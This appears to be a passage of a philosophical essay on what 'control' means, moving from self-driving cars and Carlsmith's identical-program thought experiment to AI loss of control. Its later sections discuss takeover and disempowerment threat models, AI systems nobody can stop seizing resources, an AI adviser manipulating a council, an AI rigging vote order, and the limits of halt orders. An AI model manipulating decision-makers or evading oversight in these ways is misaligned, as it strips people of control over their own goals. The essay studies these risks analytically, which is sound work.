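Talk of a control gap is useful to people who have no interest in blame. It gives parents a reason to keep their children away from the car, and a regulator a reason to have it changed. Saying that a fire is out of control is useful in the same way. But the gap is in the car's own control, and it is measured against how the car ought to respond to moral reasons, regardless of Leila's aims or the car's. If Leila wanted to drive at 100 km/h past a school and the car carried out her wish perfectly, it would have a large control gap, but she would still control its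 speed according to the functional account.

In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) proposes replacing the concept of a responsibility gap with two others. An epistemic responsibility gap exists when it is difficult to identify who is to blame. For example, the crash records might not show whether a faulty sensor or a faulty map caused the crash. A control misalignment concerns how control is distributed. For instance, a manufacturer may be able to change the speed of every car in a city overnight, while the council responsible for street safety can only ask the manufacturer to change it.

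This division separates blame from the ability to change things, which the phrase "responsibility gap" conflates. A bereaved family wants to establish who is to blame, while a resident who wants slower traffic needs to know who can slow it, even if there has never been a crash.

### Does control have a function to engineer towards?

Veluwenkamp's case study judged conceptions of control by two functions, while the functional account proposes only one. Van de Poel objects that control as such has no clearly defined function by which to judge conceptions of it. He calls control a generic concept, like freedom or nature, because laypeople and experts use it in many practices and for many purposes. In debates about self-driving cars, it serves to reduce risk and to attribute responsibility. In general debates about responsibility, it serves only to attribute responsibility. Control engineers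 use it to distinguish systems they can control from systems they can't.

Generic concepts are also so closely connected with others that nobody can redesign one in isolation. For van de Poel, changing them takes social and political intervention in a society's whole stock of concepts. But experts made specific concepts, such as meaningful human control and guidance control, for a particular purpose and have some say over their use, so they can assess and revise them in light of that purpose.

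Anyone who wants only to design better cars can accept all of this, use the concept of meaningful human control, specify what it is for, and leave the ordinary concept alone. But people still understand the word "control" through its ordinary uses. If a taxi company advertises that its driverless cars are always under human control, pedestrians may think that someone is watching the road and could brake for them. The company may mean only that the cars respond to suitable reasons and that an engineer will answer for their mistakes.

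A concept can be engineered even if it has several functions, just as people design Swiss Army knives, and van de Poel accepts that the two functions of control in self-driving cars are definite enough to work with. But they can conflict. Removing the steering wheel might reduce crashes but also remove the person who was easiest to hold responsible. A designer then has to decide how much each function matters, and the functions themselves don't determine this. The ordinary concept of control is harder still to engineer, because nobody has a complete list of its functions.

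A defender of the functional account can answer that van de Poel's list mixes what a concept does with how people use the result. Hikers and armies use maps for different purposes, but maps still have a well-defined function, which is to show where things are. Similarly, an ascription of control could indicate who can bring about what, and people could use this to reduce a risk, assign a task or choose a design. An engineer who asks whether a system is controllable also wants to know what someone could get it to do.

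This reply works well for risk and engineering, but less well for blame. People who say that the learner controlled the turn that soaked her neighbour, or who rightly call the company with the Facebook page a controller, are not telling anyone whom to ask for a different outcome. The map comparison also works only if the varied uses all depend on the same piece of information, which van de Poel disputes. One would have to show this for each use, and it is not true of the taxi company's advertisement. A pedestrian at the kerb and a lawyer preparing a claim may both ask whether the car is under human control, and the same "yes" could mislead one of them.

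## Two identical programs that cannot affect each other

A radio signal connects the pilot with the model aeroplane, and Leila's instructions have to reach the car before it can take her home. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can you control the past?* (2021) that an agent can control something without any causal connection to it. His main example is a pair of computer programs.

Someone makes a perfect copy of an AI system and runs the two programs, A and B, so far apart that even a signal travelling at the speed of light would arrive too late for either program's choice to affect the other's. Both are deterministic, so the same inputs always lead to the same behaviour. They receive the same inputs, which present each with a room, a whiteboard and some markers. If A writes "hello" on its whiteboard, B therefore writes "hello" too.

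Each program then chooses between sending the other a million dollars ("cooperating") and taking a thousand dollars for itself ("defecting"). Each wants money only for itself. This is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. A's payoffs are as follows.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
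|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| A defects | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

According to causal decision theory, agents should choose the action with the best expected effects. Since A cannot affect B, A should hold its estimate of B's choice fixed while comparing its own options. If A gives B a 1 per cent chance of cooperating, A expects $10,000 from cooperating and $11,000 from defecting. Whatever the estimate, A expects $1,000 more from defecting. Carlsmith replies that $10,000 is wrong because the programs always do the same thing, so A will get a million dollars if it cooperates and a thousand if it defects.

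Carlsmith concludes that A in effect controls what B does. A can make B dance, or bang its head against a wall, by doing the same thing itself. He told a reader that he cares more about the choice of action than about the word "control", but that there is a very real sense in which A gets to choose what B writes.

### What A can get onto B's whiteboard

Suppose A wants B's whiteboard to say "hello". A writes "hello" on its own board, and B does the same for its own reasons, which are exactly like A's. Unlike the car that ignored Leila and happened to drive to her street, B does not match A's wish by coincidence, because if A had wanted "goodbye", B would have wanted it too. But whatever makes A the controller of B's board also makes B the controller of A's. Carlsmith accepts this and says that each is the other's puppet, or, more accurately, that neither is.

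A has as wide a range of messages for B's board as for its own, but a much narrower range for the two boards together. Only two of the four combinations of cooperating and defecting can occur, and with 100 possible messages, only 100 of the 10,000 pairs can. A could not make the boards differ even for a prize of ten million dollars, just as the pilot could not close the gap between two planes controlled by one transmitter.

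Given its inputs, a deterministic program can write only one message, so one could object that A's range is narrower still. The same objection would apply to A's own whiteboard and, if the world is deterministic, to everything people do. Carlsmith is a compatibilist, meaning he believes people can choose freely even if earlier events determine their choices. To measure anyone's range in a deterministic world, one has to ask what would happen if they had a different goal, even though they could not have had it.

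A always succeeds as long as both rooms stay identical. If something happens in only one room, A can do nothing about it. For example, if someone wiped B's board, A would not detect it. Unlike the autopilot, which measured the plane's altitude, A receives no measurements from B's room.

Some differences between the rooms may not matter. If A has a blue hat and B a red one, they might draw different pictures but still make the same choice about the money. Carlsmith thinks a strong correlation is enough to give A a reason to cooperate. But the correlation could be very weak. Carlsmith wonders whether someone reading about prison camps in the First World War should be kinder today because people's kindness is slightly correlated with the guards'. Carlsmith isn't sure whether to take this idea seriously.

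Suppose a visitor hears that A controls B's whiteboard, enters A's room and asks A to get "hello" onto B's whiteboard. A writes "hello" on its own board. But nobody has entered B's room, so B writes whatever it was going to write anyway. The visitor was relying on the two programs having the same inputs, and the request made their inputs different. The visitor should instead ask whoever supplies the inputs to both rooms.

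If the visitor instead looks at A's board without disturbing A, they can learn what B's board says, but A gives them no way to change what B writes.

The statement that A controls B's choice helps A get what it wants, because A can respond by cooperating and collect a million dollars. The same statement misleads almost anyone else who tries to act on it.

### A barometer and a storm

Defenders of causal decision theory can explain why the whiteboards match without claiming that A has any power over B. The programs have the same code and the same inputs, and a shared origin can produce a perfect correlation between two things even when neither affects the other. Falling air pressure, for example, both lowers a barometer's needle and brings storms. A falling needle is a good sign of a storm, but holding the needle up would not prevent one.

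Suppose the needle drops on 20 days out of 100, and a storm follows on 16 of them. There are also storms on 4 of the other 80 days. The chance of a storm is 80 per cent when the needle drops and 5 per cent when it doesn't, so ΔP is 0.75. Suppose instead that someone sets the needle by hand each day, choosing its position at random. Because this doesn't affect the weather, the chance of a storm is 20 per cent whether the needle is up or down, and ΔP is zero.

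In *The practical arrow*, Price gives a similar example about the past. A woman's choice of a particular doughnut might be a sign, to someone watching her, that she grew up in Berlin. But even if she had forgotten where she grew up, it would make no sense for her to choose it in order to have grown up there, because choosing it for that reason would undermine the usual correlation.

On the view of causation that Price developed with Peter Menzies, one thing causes another if the two stay correlated when an agent controls the first. If parents choose to raise a child in Berlin, the child may well crave doughnuts later, so the childhood can cause the craving. But if an experimenter gives an adult a craving for doughnuts, that doesn't make it more likely that the adult grew up in Berlin.

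The barometer fails this test whoever moves the needle. It also fails the functional account, because it has no goals of its own and nobody can use it to get the weather they want. With the programs, the result depends on who does the writing. B's board will always match A's if A decides what to write based on the inputs they share, but not if a visitor takes hold of A's marker and writes something. By Price and Menzies's test, A's choice might therefore even count as a cause of B's message from A's point of view, although no signal can pass between them.

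Someone who rejects that conclusion can compare A's decision to the needle, since the code and the inputs determine the decision as the air pressure determines the needle's position. But the code and the inputs also determine what A writes on its own whiteboard, and A still controls that board. To explain why A controls its own board and not the other, a defender of the causal view has to point to the causal chain from A's decision to A's board, but Carlsmith disputes that control requires such a chain.

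Price separates observers from agents by direction of fit, as the functional account separates knowledge from control. Price imagines angels who sit on people's shoulders and predict what they will do, but have no wishes about the material world and no power to act in it. An angel on A's shoulder could only treat A's message as a sign of B's, whereas A finds out what will be written on B's board by deciding what to write.

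### Soares on who does the controlling

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sent Carlsmith notes on the essay and later published them with some of Carlsmith's answers. Soares agrees that A should cooperate, but thinks the case seems like magic only because Carlsmith uses "you" for a single physical copy. He holds that if the same mind is running in two places, there is no further fact about which one is you; both are, so any message you write appears in both places.

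People rarely have perfect copies, but they often make particular decisions in the same way. Soares's example is a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together. A hunter who tries it alone gets nothing and would have done better to hunt a hare. If both hunters work this out, they will both go for the stag. They would still draw different pictures if someone asked each of them to draw something to make a child laugh. Soares therefore says the shared calculation controls both hunters, and neither hunter controls the other.

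Carlsmith answers that he identifies with his whole self. If a squid-like creature ten light years away used his decision procedure, he would still feel he was controlling something else, very far away. He finds Soares's way of talking coherent and suspects they would soon be arguing only about words. When Carlsmith asks whether he controls the algorithm's output, Soares replies that "the algorithm controls the output of me".

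The choice of words matters for the functional account because nobody can ask a favour of an algorithm, or of a desire for ice cream. Saying that the algorithm controls both programs explains why they match and helps predict what a third copy would do. A hearer who wants a different message would need to find someone who can rewrite the code before it runs, and that person's control would be causal.

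### Acting on what has already happened

Carlsmith extends the case to the past. Suppose someone stores a copy of A on Monday, along with the inputs that A will receive by Friday. On Friday A decides to cooperate. Anyone who then runs the stored copy with those inputs will see it cooperate too. Its code and inputs already determined this on Monday, so Carlsmith says that A gets to choose on Friday what was true all along.

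This does not change the past the way someone can replace the milk in a fridge with juice. Carlsmith argues that nobody can change the future of a deterministic world that way either, yet people still have good reason to make decisions about it. A defender of the causal view can reply that the code and inputs that existed on Monday caused A's choice on Friday, not the reverse.

The philosopher Michael Dummett's *Bringing About the Past* (1964) discusses a chief who dances so that the young men of his tribe will have been brave on a lion hunt. The hunt is over, but no news has arrived. One objection is that the dance is unnecessary if the men were brave and useless if they were not. Dummett answers that, by the same reasoning, people should not take cover in an air raid, since either a bomb will kill them or it won't.

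It would be hard to prove the chief wrong by experiment. Ask Philosopher's *Bringing about the past* (2014) lists three ways to explain away a report that the men were cowardly on the hunt. The chief may have been unable to dance, perhaps because of a broken ankle. If he did dance, he can say that dancing only makes bravery more likely, or that the report was false. Even a perfect correlation between dancing and bravery would not show that the dance worked, because the men's bravery might have caused the dance.

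Dummett's defence of the chief depends on limiting what the chief can know. If the chief could find out for certain that the men had been cowards and then dance anyway, he would break the correlation. Garrett (2016), in *Dummett on Bringing About the Past*, agrees that bringing about the past is no more problematic than bringing about the future, but argues that Dummett need not restrict the agent's knowledge. In Carlsmith's case the restriction is part of the set-up. If A saw B's finished message before writing its own, A would have an input that B lacked, and could write something different.

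### Why people control only the future

Many physical laws allow one to calculate both the past and the future from the present. If such laws are deterministic, a different decision today would imply a different past, which makes it puzzling that people seem to control only the future. Loew (2016), in *The Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, examines an explanation by the philosopher David Albert. Albert hypothesizes that the early universe was in a particular state of very low entropy, or disorder, and holds that state fixed when asking what would have been different if someone had made another decision. Records such as photographs and receipts then remain reliable, and the events they record would have happened anyway.

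Some past events have left no such records, and a few might still depend on what someone decides now. Albert adds three conditions to explain why this would not amount to control.

| Condition | When it rules out control | Does it rule out A's control of B's board? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | The agent cannot know when the outcome depends on the decision | No, A knows that B will write the same message |
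| Correlation | A law-like correlation links the decision with another agent's | Yes |
| Fragility | The dependence disappears if the agent makes the same decision for another reason | Not if the reason comes from inputs that B shares |

Fragility deals with an example from Mathias Frisch. A pianist cannot remember whether she has already played a repeated passage, and decides to play the second ending. She knows the piece well, so her decision is good evidence that she has already played the first ending. But if someone offers her a million dollars to have played the first ending, and she plays the second one for the money, her decision is no longer evidence about what she played before.

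Loew argues that these conditions would explain the lack of control over the past even without the hypothesis about the early universe. Dropping the hypothesis may even help explain why the past's dependence on decisions is fragile. According to the laws alone, almost any slight change to the present microscopic state of a cooked egg would imply a past in which nobody had cracked it. Many past events might then depend on a person's decision, but the dependence would vanish if anything else were slightly different, including the person's reasons.

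Correlation is the only condition that clearly counts against A, and Loew rejects it. Two experienced firefighters who notice the same signs of danger will probably both decide to leave a burning building, but each still controls their own decision. Without this condition, A could pass Albert's test. But the firefighters do not control each other. If one left because her phone rang, the other would stay, so the dependence between their decisions is fragile.

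A's control over B's board looks just as fragile if one includes circumstances in which only A gets a phone call. A visitor with a request has to consider these, since the request would reach only A. The control looks perfect if one includes only circumstances in which both programs have the same inputs. A has reason to consider only those when it is choosing what to do and knows that B's inputs are the same as its own.

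### Does "ability" mean causal ability?

On the functional account, A controls B's board if, for a range of messages A might want there, the board would show whichever one A wanted. We can work out what the board would show in two ways. We can hold fixed everything A cannot causally affect, including what B writes, and change only A's goal. B's message then stays the same, so A does not control it. Or we can hold fixed the fact that both programs have the same code and inputs, in which case changing A's goal also changes B's goal and message.

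The definition does not specify which of these to use. Adding a rule to hold fixed whatever A cannot change would not help, because people disagree about what A can change.

Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* offers a way to agree with Carlsmith about the money without ascribing control. The argument uses Arif Ahmed's bet, in which someone certain that the world is deterministic must either raise an arm or keep it down. The payoff depends on whether yesterday's state of the universe and the laws of nature together determine that the arm will stay down.

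| | The past determines that the arm stays down | It does not |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Keep it down | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

If the past is held fixed, raising the arm is $9 better in both columns. But in a deterministic world, anyone who raises an arm is in the second column and loses a dollar, while anyone who keeps it down is in the first and wins a dollar. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the person should keep the arm down. Kment thinks people should hold fixed the facts that their decision does not causally affect, but judge each option assuming it is compatible with those facts.

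By that rule A should cooperate. A and B share code and inputs, so A can cooperate only if B does. Kment still denies that the decision has any causal effect on the past, and takes no position on whether people can regard an action as under their control when such facts determine it. A could therefore get its million dollars by relying on "B will do whatever I do", without adding that it controls B. This weakens the case for saying that A controls B just because the idea of control is useful to A.

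The functional account gives some reason to reserve the word "control" for causal control, since other hearers usually need an agent who can respond to a request without breaking the link to the outcome. But a request is also a cause. Suppose the visitor also has a perfect copy, who enters B's room with the same request at the same point in the program. Both boards will then show "hello", and the visitor to A's room can rely on this. We can then ask whether the visitor can get "hello" onto B's board, which is the same question Carlsmith raised about A.

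The account therefore cannot settle the dispute without first assuming what ability requires. Ordinary speakers can usually leave that question open because visitors rarely have copies making the same request elsewhere. Someone who wants B's whiteboard to show something different from A's has to get a message to B's room.

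## Whether humanity stays in control as AI advances

Getting a message to an AI system helps only if the system acts on it. People who warn that humanity could "lose control" of AI mostly have in mind systems that would not act on such messages. But the phrase can also mean that people can no longer achieve their aims, regardless of what AI systems do. Suppose a hospital runs out of medicines because the AI software that plans its supplier's deliveries has broken down. An engineer can switch the software off at any time, so people can still constrain it, but the hospital has no medicines.

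The two kinds of loss can occur separately or together.

| | People can get what they aim at | People cannot get what they aim at |
|---|---|---|
| People can constrain the AI system | The software plans deliveries well, and staff can overrule it | The supplier switches off faulty software, but has dismissed the staff who could plan without it |
| People cannot constrain the AI system | AI systems that nobody can stop settle the rest of the galaxy and leave the Earth alone | AI systems that nobody can stop take the land and energy that people need |

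They also require different responses. If nobody can stop the software, the supplier should disconnect it from everything it can affect. If the software is off and nobody can plan deliveries, the hospital should look for another supplier.

### The ability to set goals and achieve them

*Reframing AI Loss of Control*, by Ze Shen Chin, Maurice Chiodo, Dennis Müller and Coleman Snell, says that people who write about losing control rarely define control. Many of the definitions of loss of control it reviews concern the AI system itself. Somani and colleagues, for example, describe situations in which "human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results. Others describe AI systems that operate outside human control or actively undermine it. Chin and colleagues find such definitions useful but incomplete, because they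 often imply that people who lose control of an AI system will also lose the ability to get what they want, without explaining how.

"The Function of Ascribing Control" defines being in control as being able to choose goals that are within plausible reach but not a foregone conclusion, and then reliably achieve them. A goal is one or more states of the world that someone desires. Nobody can plausibly attain faster-than-light travel, and nobody can reliably win the lottery without cheating. The sun will rise whatever anyone does, so people don't control the sunrise even though they want it. What counts as plausible depends on the context. Sending someone to the moon was not a plausible goal for most of history, but it was by the middle of the twentieth century.

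The definition doesn't mention any particular thing that an agent controls. Chin and colleagues point out that a farmer who cannot cook will go hungry even after a great harvest. Like the functional account, they connect control with goals and reliability, but they also require the ability to choose goals, which a patient in a coma has lost.

"The Function of Ascribing Control" calls whoever sets a goal an "entity", and whatever the entity uses to achieve it a "system". An entity can be a person, a company, a research community or an AI system that behaves as if it had goals. In one example, a delivery company is the entity, and its system includes its trucks, drivers, rules and bonuses. Each driver is also an entity with a smaller system, mainly a truck and a plan for the journey.

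One of the four requirements for the company to be in control is that it can set goals and change them. When bad weather closes a road, it can reroute, delay or cancel the delivery. A company that could only repeat the order to take the closed road would fail this requirement.

It also needs a working control loop, which means sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. The company might use barcode scans to find out which parcels have arrived, and then change the routes or offer a bonus. Drivers have control loops too, which can fail at any stage. Low sun can blind a driver, alcohol can impair the driver's judgement, and the brakes can fail.

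According to Ashby's law of requisite variety, the company must have enough capacity to cope with disturbances. It can send another truck if one crashes, but if an earthquake stops most of its drivers, it cannot deliver on time however well it plans.

Finally, the drivers' goals must be aligned enough with the company's. A driver's wish to learn the guitar after work doesn't matter to the company. But if a driver steals a truckload of goods, the driver, not the company, is in control. This requirement can conflict with the need for capacity. Forbidding drivers to leave their routes makes theft harder but also leaves them stuck when a bridge floods.

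### Losing control when no AI gains it

Now suppose the company gives the planning to an AI system. Managers who overestimate the system may promise next-day delivery to places that no truck can reach in a day. The system may misread the scans. The company may dismiss so many planners that it cannot manage an unusual week. Or the system may try to maximize scans, even if drivers scan parcels and keep them. Each failure concerns a different requirement, and in each one the company loses control that the AI system does not gain.

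Chin and colleagues discuss a similar case at the fintech company Klarna. Its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month and answered routine questions quickly, so Klarna hired fewer people. But service got much worse in unusual cases, and Klarna went back to hiring. Klarna had become less able to provide the service it wanted, even though the assistant had not taken over customer service to pursue its own aims.

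Several organisations can also lose control at once. Suppose the hospital has two suppliers, each of which fails to deliver on one day in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If all the failures come from an AI service they share, both fail on one day in 100, or three to four times a year. Neither supplier has become less reliable, but the hospital has much less control over whether it gets its medicines. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies accounted for 88 per cent of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces in 2025.

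"The Function of Ascribing Control" argues convincingly that people can lose control without any AI gaining it, but it sometimes applies the term too widely. It gives missing a train as an everyday example of losing control. Someone who misses one train in fifty still catches trains reliably, so by the paper's own definition that person may not have lost control.

### Powerful AI and powerless people

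In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales asks whether people must lose power if AI systems gain it. The answer depends on whether "power" means power-over, the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, or power-to, the capacity to do a wide range of things. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich and so gain power-to, but patients gain it too because they live longer and in better health.

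The usual argument that AI systems will seek power is that money, energy and technology help with almost any goal. This argument concerns power-to, the ability to achieve goals, so it doesn't follow directly that people will lose power. Bales describes three ways they still might. In domination, AI systems have illegitimate power over people. In incapacitation, people lose the power to build good lives, for instance because they cannot get food or shelter. In disenfranchisement, people lose their influence over the direction of civilisation.

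AI systems might seek power over people to use their labour or stop them from interfering. But weak systems could not get this power, and very strong ones might neither need human labour nor fear human interference. Bales calls the range of capability between these extremes the "Goldilocks zone", and it may not exist. Even within it, AI systems might do better by trading with people than by using force, as countries often do. AI systems could also take resources that people need without controlling anybody, but they would probably take nearly everything only if their goals were almost unlimited. Bales thinks the case for radical disempowerment is fairly strong assuming that AI systems will be extremely capable and have almost unlimited goals, but he finds the arguments for these assumptions speculative.

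Incapacitation is clearly a loss of control by Chin and colleagues' definition. Whether disenfranchisement is one may depend on what people want. In one of Bales's scenarios, AI systems control most of the galaxy while people keep the Earth and live well there. These people have lost control if they want a say in the galaxy's future, but perhaps not if they only want a good life on Earth.

Domination is harder to classify because, on some views, AI systems dominate people if they could control them illegitimately, even if they never do. Suppose AI systems could block any human plan but have not blocked one yet. People might then be like the learner in the dual-control car, who got her way only because she wanted to turn right. If the AI systems would block certain plans, people don't control those outcomes. If they wouldn't block any, people still have control for now, but that control depends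 on the systems' goals staying the same. The possibility that those goals will change matters a great deal to someone planning for their grandchildren, but little to someone planning dinner.

Chin and colleagues report Sven Nyholm's argument that self-control is usually good but control over others is not, with slavery as the obvious example, and that some forms of control over AI systems may therefore be undesirable. In reply, Vacek suggests that people should have limited but still considerable control over AI. They disagree about how much control people should have. We can say that a slaveholder controls a plantation without approving of it, and anyone trying to free the people there needs to know who controls it. Chin and colleagues can accept Nyholm's point because, under their definition, people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems.

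### What a halt order achieves

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes safeguards for the company's most capable models from training to release. They include a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) links the changes to a July incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident showed that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

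A halt order only stops a job from producing anything more. This is valuable if the job is doing harm, but someone has to notice the harm first. Suppose monitoring software takes ten minutes to flag a problem, staff take five minutes to decide what to do, and the halt takes 35 seconds. The output then stops after 15 minutes and 35 seconds, and the halt accounts for less than 4 per cent of that delay. If the model has already sent a file to another computer, stopping the job doesn't bring the file back.

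The order also does nothing to achieve the job's purpose. If OpenAI wants a model to find flaws in a program and the model does it badly, halting the job leaves OpenAI without a list of flaws. In Chin and colleagues' terms, a halt is an intervention, which is only one part of a control loop. OpenAI would still need to find out what went wrong and have another way to get the work done.

A halt order could give people back control over an AI system while reducing their control over what they use it for. Stopping a research job usually does little harm to outsiders, but stopping a system that plans a hospital's deliveries would also stop the deliveries unless somebody else could plan them. Chin and colleagues warn that an organisation may become unwilling to change an AI system because replacing it would cost too much.

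OpenAI has the power to give the order. A member of the public who wants a job stopped has to persuade the company, or a court or government that can compel it, so being told that "humanity" can switch the model off would not help them much.

### Goals that shrink to fit the world

Anyone who defines control in terms of achieving goals has to explain what happens when people want less. Suppose a town council has ten goals but can achieve only four, because companies run by AI systems own most of the land. Over the years the council stops wanting the other six. Its success rate rises from 40 to 100 per cent, although it can do no more than before.

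Chin and colleagues seem to imply that the council has gained control. In a more formal version of their definition, an entity is in control if it sets only plausible goals and always has a system that can reliably achieve them. The council meets this condition only after giving up the six goals. Excluding goals that are foregone conclusions doesn't solve the problem, because the other four goals still take work.

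"The Function of Ascribing Control" gives a partial answer. It treats changing goals as a normal part of being in control. For example, someone who has applied for many jobs without success may decide to retire early. But giving up at the first failure is a loss of control, and new goals should not work against higher-level ones. If the council still wants its residents to be healthy, giving up its plan for a clinic may conflict with that aim. This answer fails if the council also stops caring about health, because the change then has no higher-level goal to conflict with.

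A better answer is that the council should count as having the ability to achieve a goal only if it would succeed after adopting that goal. By this test, it could achieve four of the ten goals before its wishes changed, and it can still achieve the same four. This is the council's "range" in the functional account, and a resident who wants a clinic needs to know it.

To compare humanity's control at two dates, one would then count how many goals on a fixed list people could achieve at each date, whether or not they still wanted to. The result depends on which goals are listed. Chin and colleagues note that few people can still light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but that matches have made people better at lighting fires. Measured control would therefore fall if the listed goal were "rub sticks until they burn" and rise if it were "light a fire". A fair list would also have to include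 goals that new technology has made possible.

### Goals that someone else has shaped

An AI system could also change what people want and then give it to them. Bales notes that people can exercise power by shaping others' beliefs and preferences to suit their own interests. AI systems could influence civilisation in this way while people still made the decisions.

Chin and colleagues describe a field experiment that Gauthier and colleagues ran in 2023 with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Switching on the algorithmic feed shifted users' political attitudes in a conservative direction, and the change remained after they switched back to the chronological feed. Chin and colleagues regard such influence as a threat to control when it gives people goals that work against their higher-level goals. As with the council, this test does not cover a manipulator who changes the higher-level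 goals too. Outside influence alone cannot be enough to take away control, since parents, teachers and friends also shape what people want.

When an AI influences a decision, it helps to ask whether the influence would continue. Suppose a council's AI adviser persuades it to build a data centre instead of a school. If the adviser would change the council's mind again whenever it began to prefer the school, the council gets its way only while it wants what the adviser wants. Residents who want a school should then try to have the adviser replaced. If instead someone switches the adviser off after it has persuaded the council once, the council can still build either, and residents can try to persuade it themselves. The council may have good reason to complain that the adviser deceived it, but it has not lost control over what it builds.

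OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation and loss of control as separate risks. The case of the adviser shows why both categories are useful and why they can overlap. The requirement that people set their own goals draws attention to the adviser, whom a count of the council's successes would miss. But applying that requirement depends on knowing what would happen if the council tried to set a different goal.

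### Whether humanity has any goals

Chin and colleagues accept that humanity has no central authority, explicit objectives or designed control loop. They hold that its goals emerge from what billions of people and many institutions do. In their account, people can infer a group's goals from its behaviour. For example, one can say that mathematics as a field aims to discover truths, although nobody set it that goal.

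This makes it easy to repeat the mistake of treating wherever the model plane lands as the wind's goal. If whatever humanity brings about counts as what it wanted, humanity can never fail. We need some evidence of the goal apart from the result. Chin and colleagues give the example of the ozone layer. People noticed that chemicals called CFCs were thinning it, agreed to ban them and did so, and the layer gradually began to recover. The agreement shows what people were trying to do, whether or not the ban worked.

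A shared goal is not enough for control. All the countries in an arms race may want peace, but they have no reliable way to achieve it, and each keeps building weapons because it fears the others.

In other cases a group has no common goal, even though all its members know what they want. Suppose three equally large groups of countries disagree about advanced AI.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
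|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Halt development | License developers | Leave developers free |
| Group B | License developers | Leave developers free | Halt development |
| Group C | Leave developers free | Halt development | License developers |

Groups A and C prefer a halt over licences, A and B prefer licences over freedom, and B and C prefer freedom over a halt. Whichever option the countries adopt, two thirds of them would prefer the same alternative.

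The countries can still reach a decision by voting on two options and then putting the winner against the third. If they start with a halt against licences, the halt wins and then loses to freedom. If they start with licences against freedom, a halt wins in the end. If they start with freedom against a halt, licences win in the end. As long as everyone votes for the option they prefer, whoever chooses the order of the votes can get any of the three outcomes. If the countries let an AI system choose the order, it could control the result even though people cast every vote.

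If an entity must set its own goals to be in control, the countries may not be in control as a group. They have a procedure for making decisions, but those decisions need not express any goal the group has. Each country may still control a great deal within its own borders, so the lack of a common goal doesn't mean that nobody has control.

The statement "humanity is in control" is a poor guide to who has control. By Bales's definition, humanity would not be disenfranchised if a single human dictator determined the direction of civilisation, although almost everyone would have lost their say. Chin and colleagues rightly insist on asking who is in control and at what level. For example, a country that wants a different result from the vote needs to know who chooses the order.
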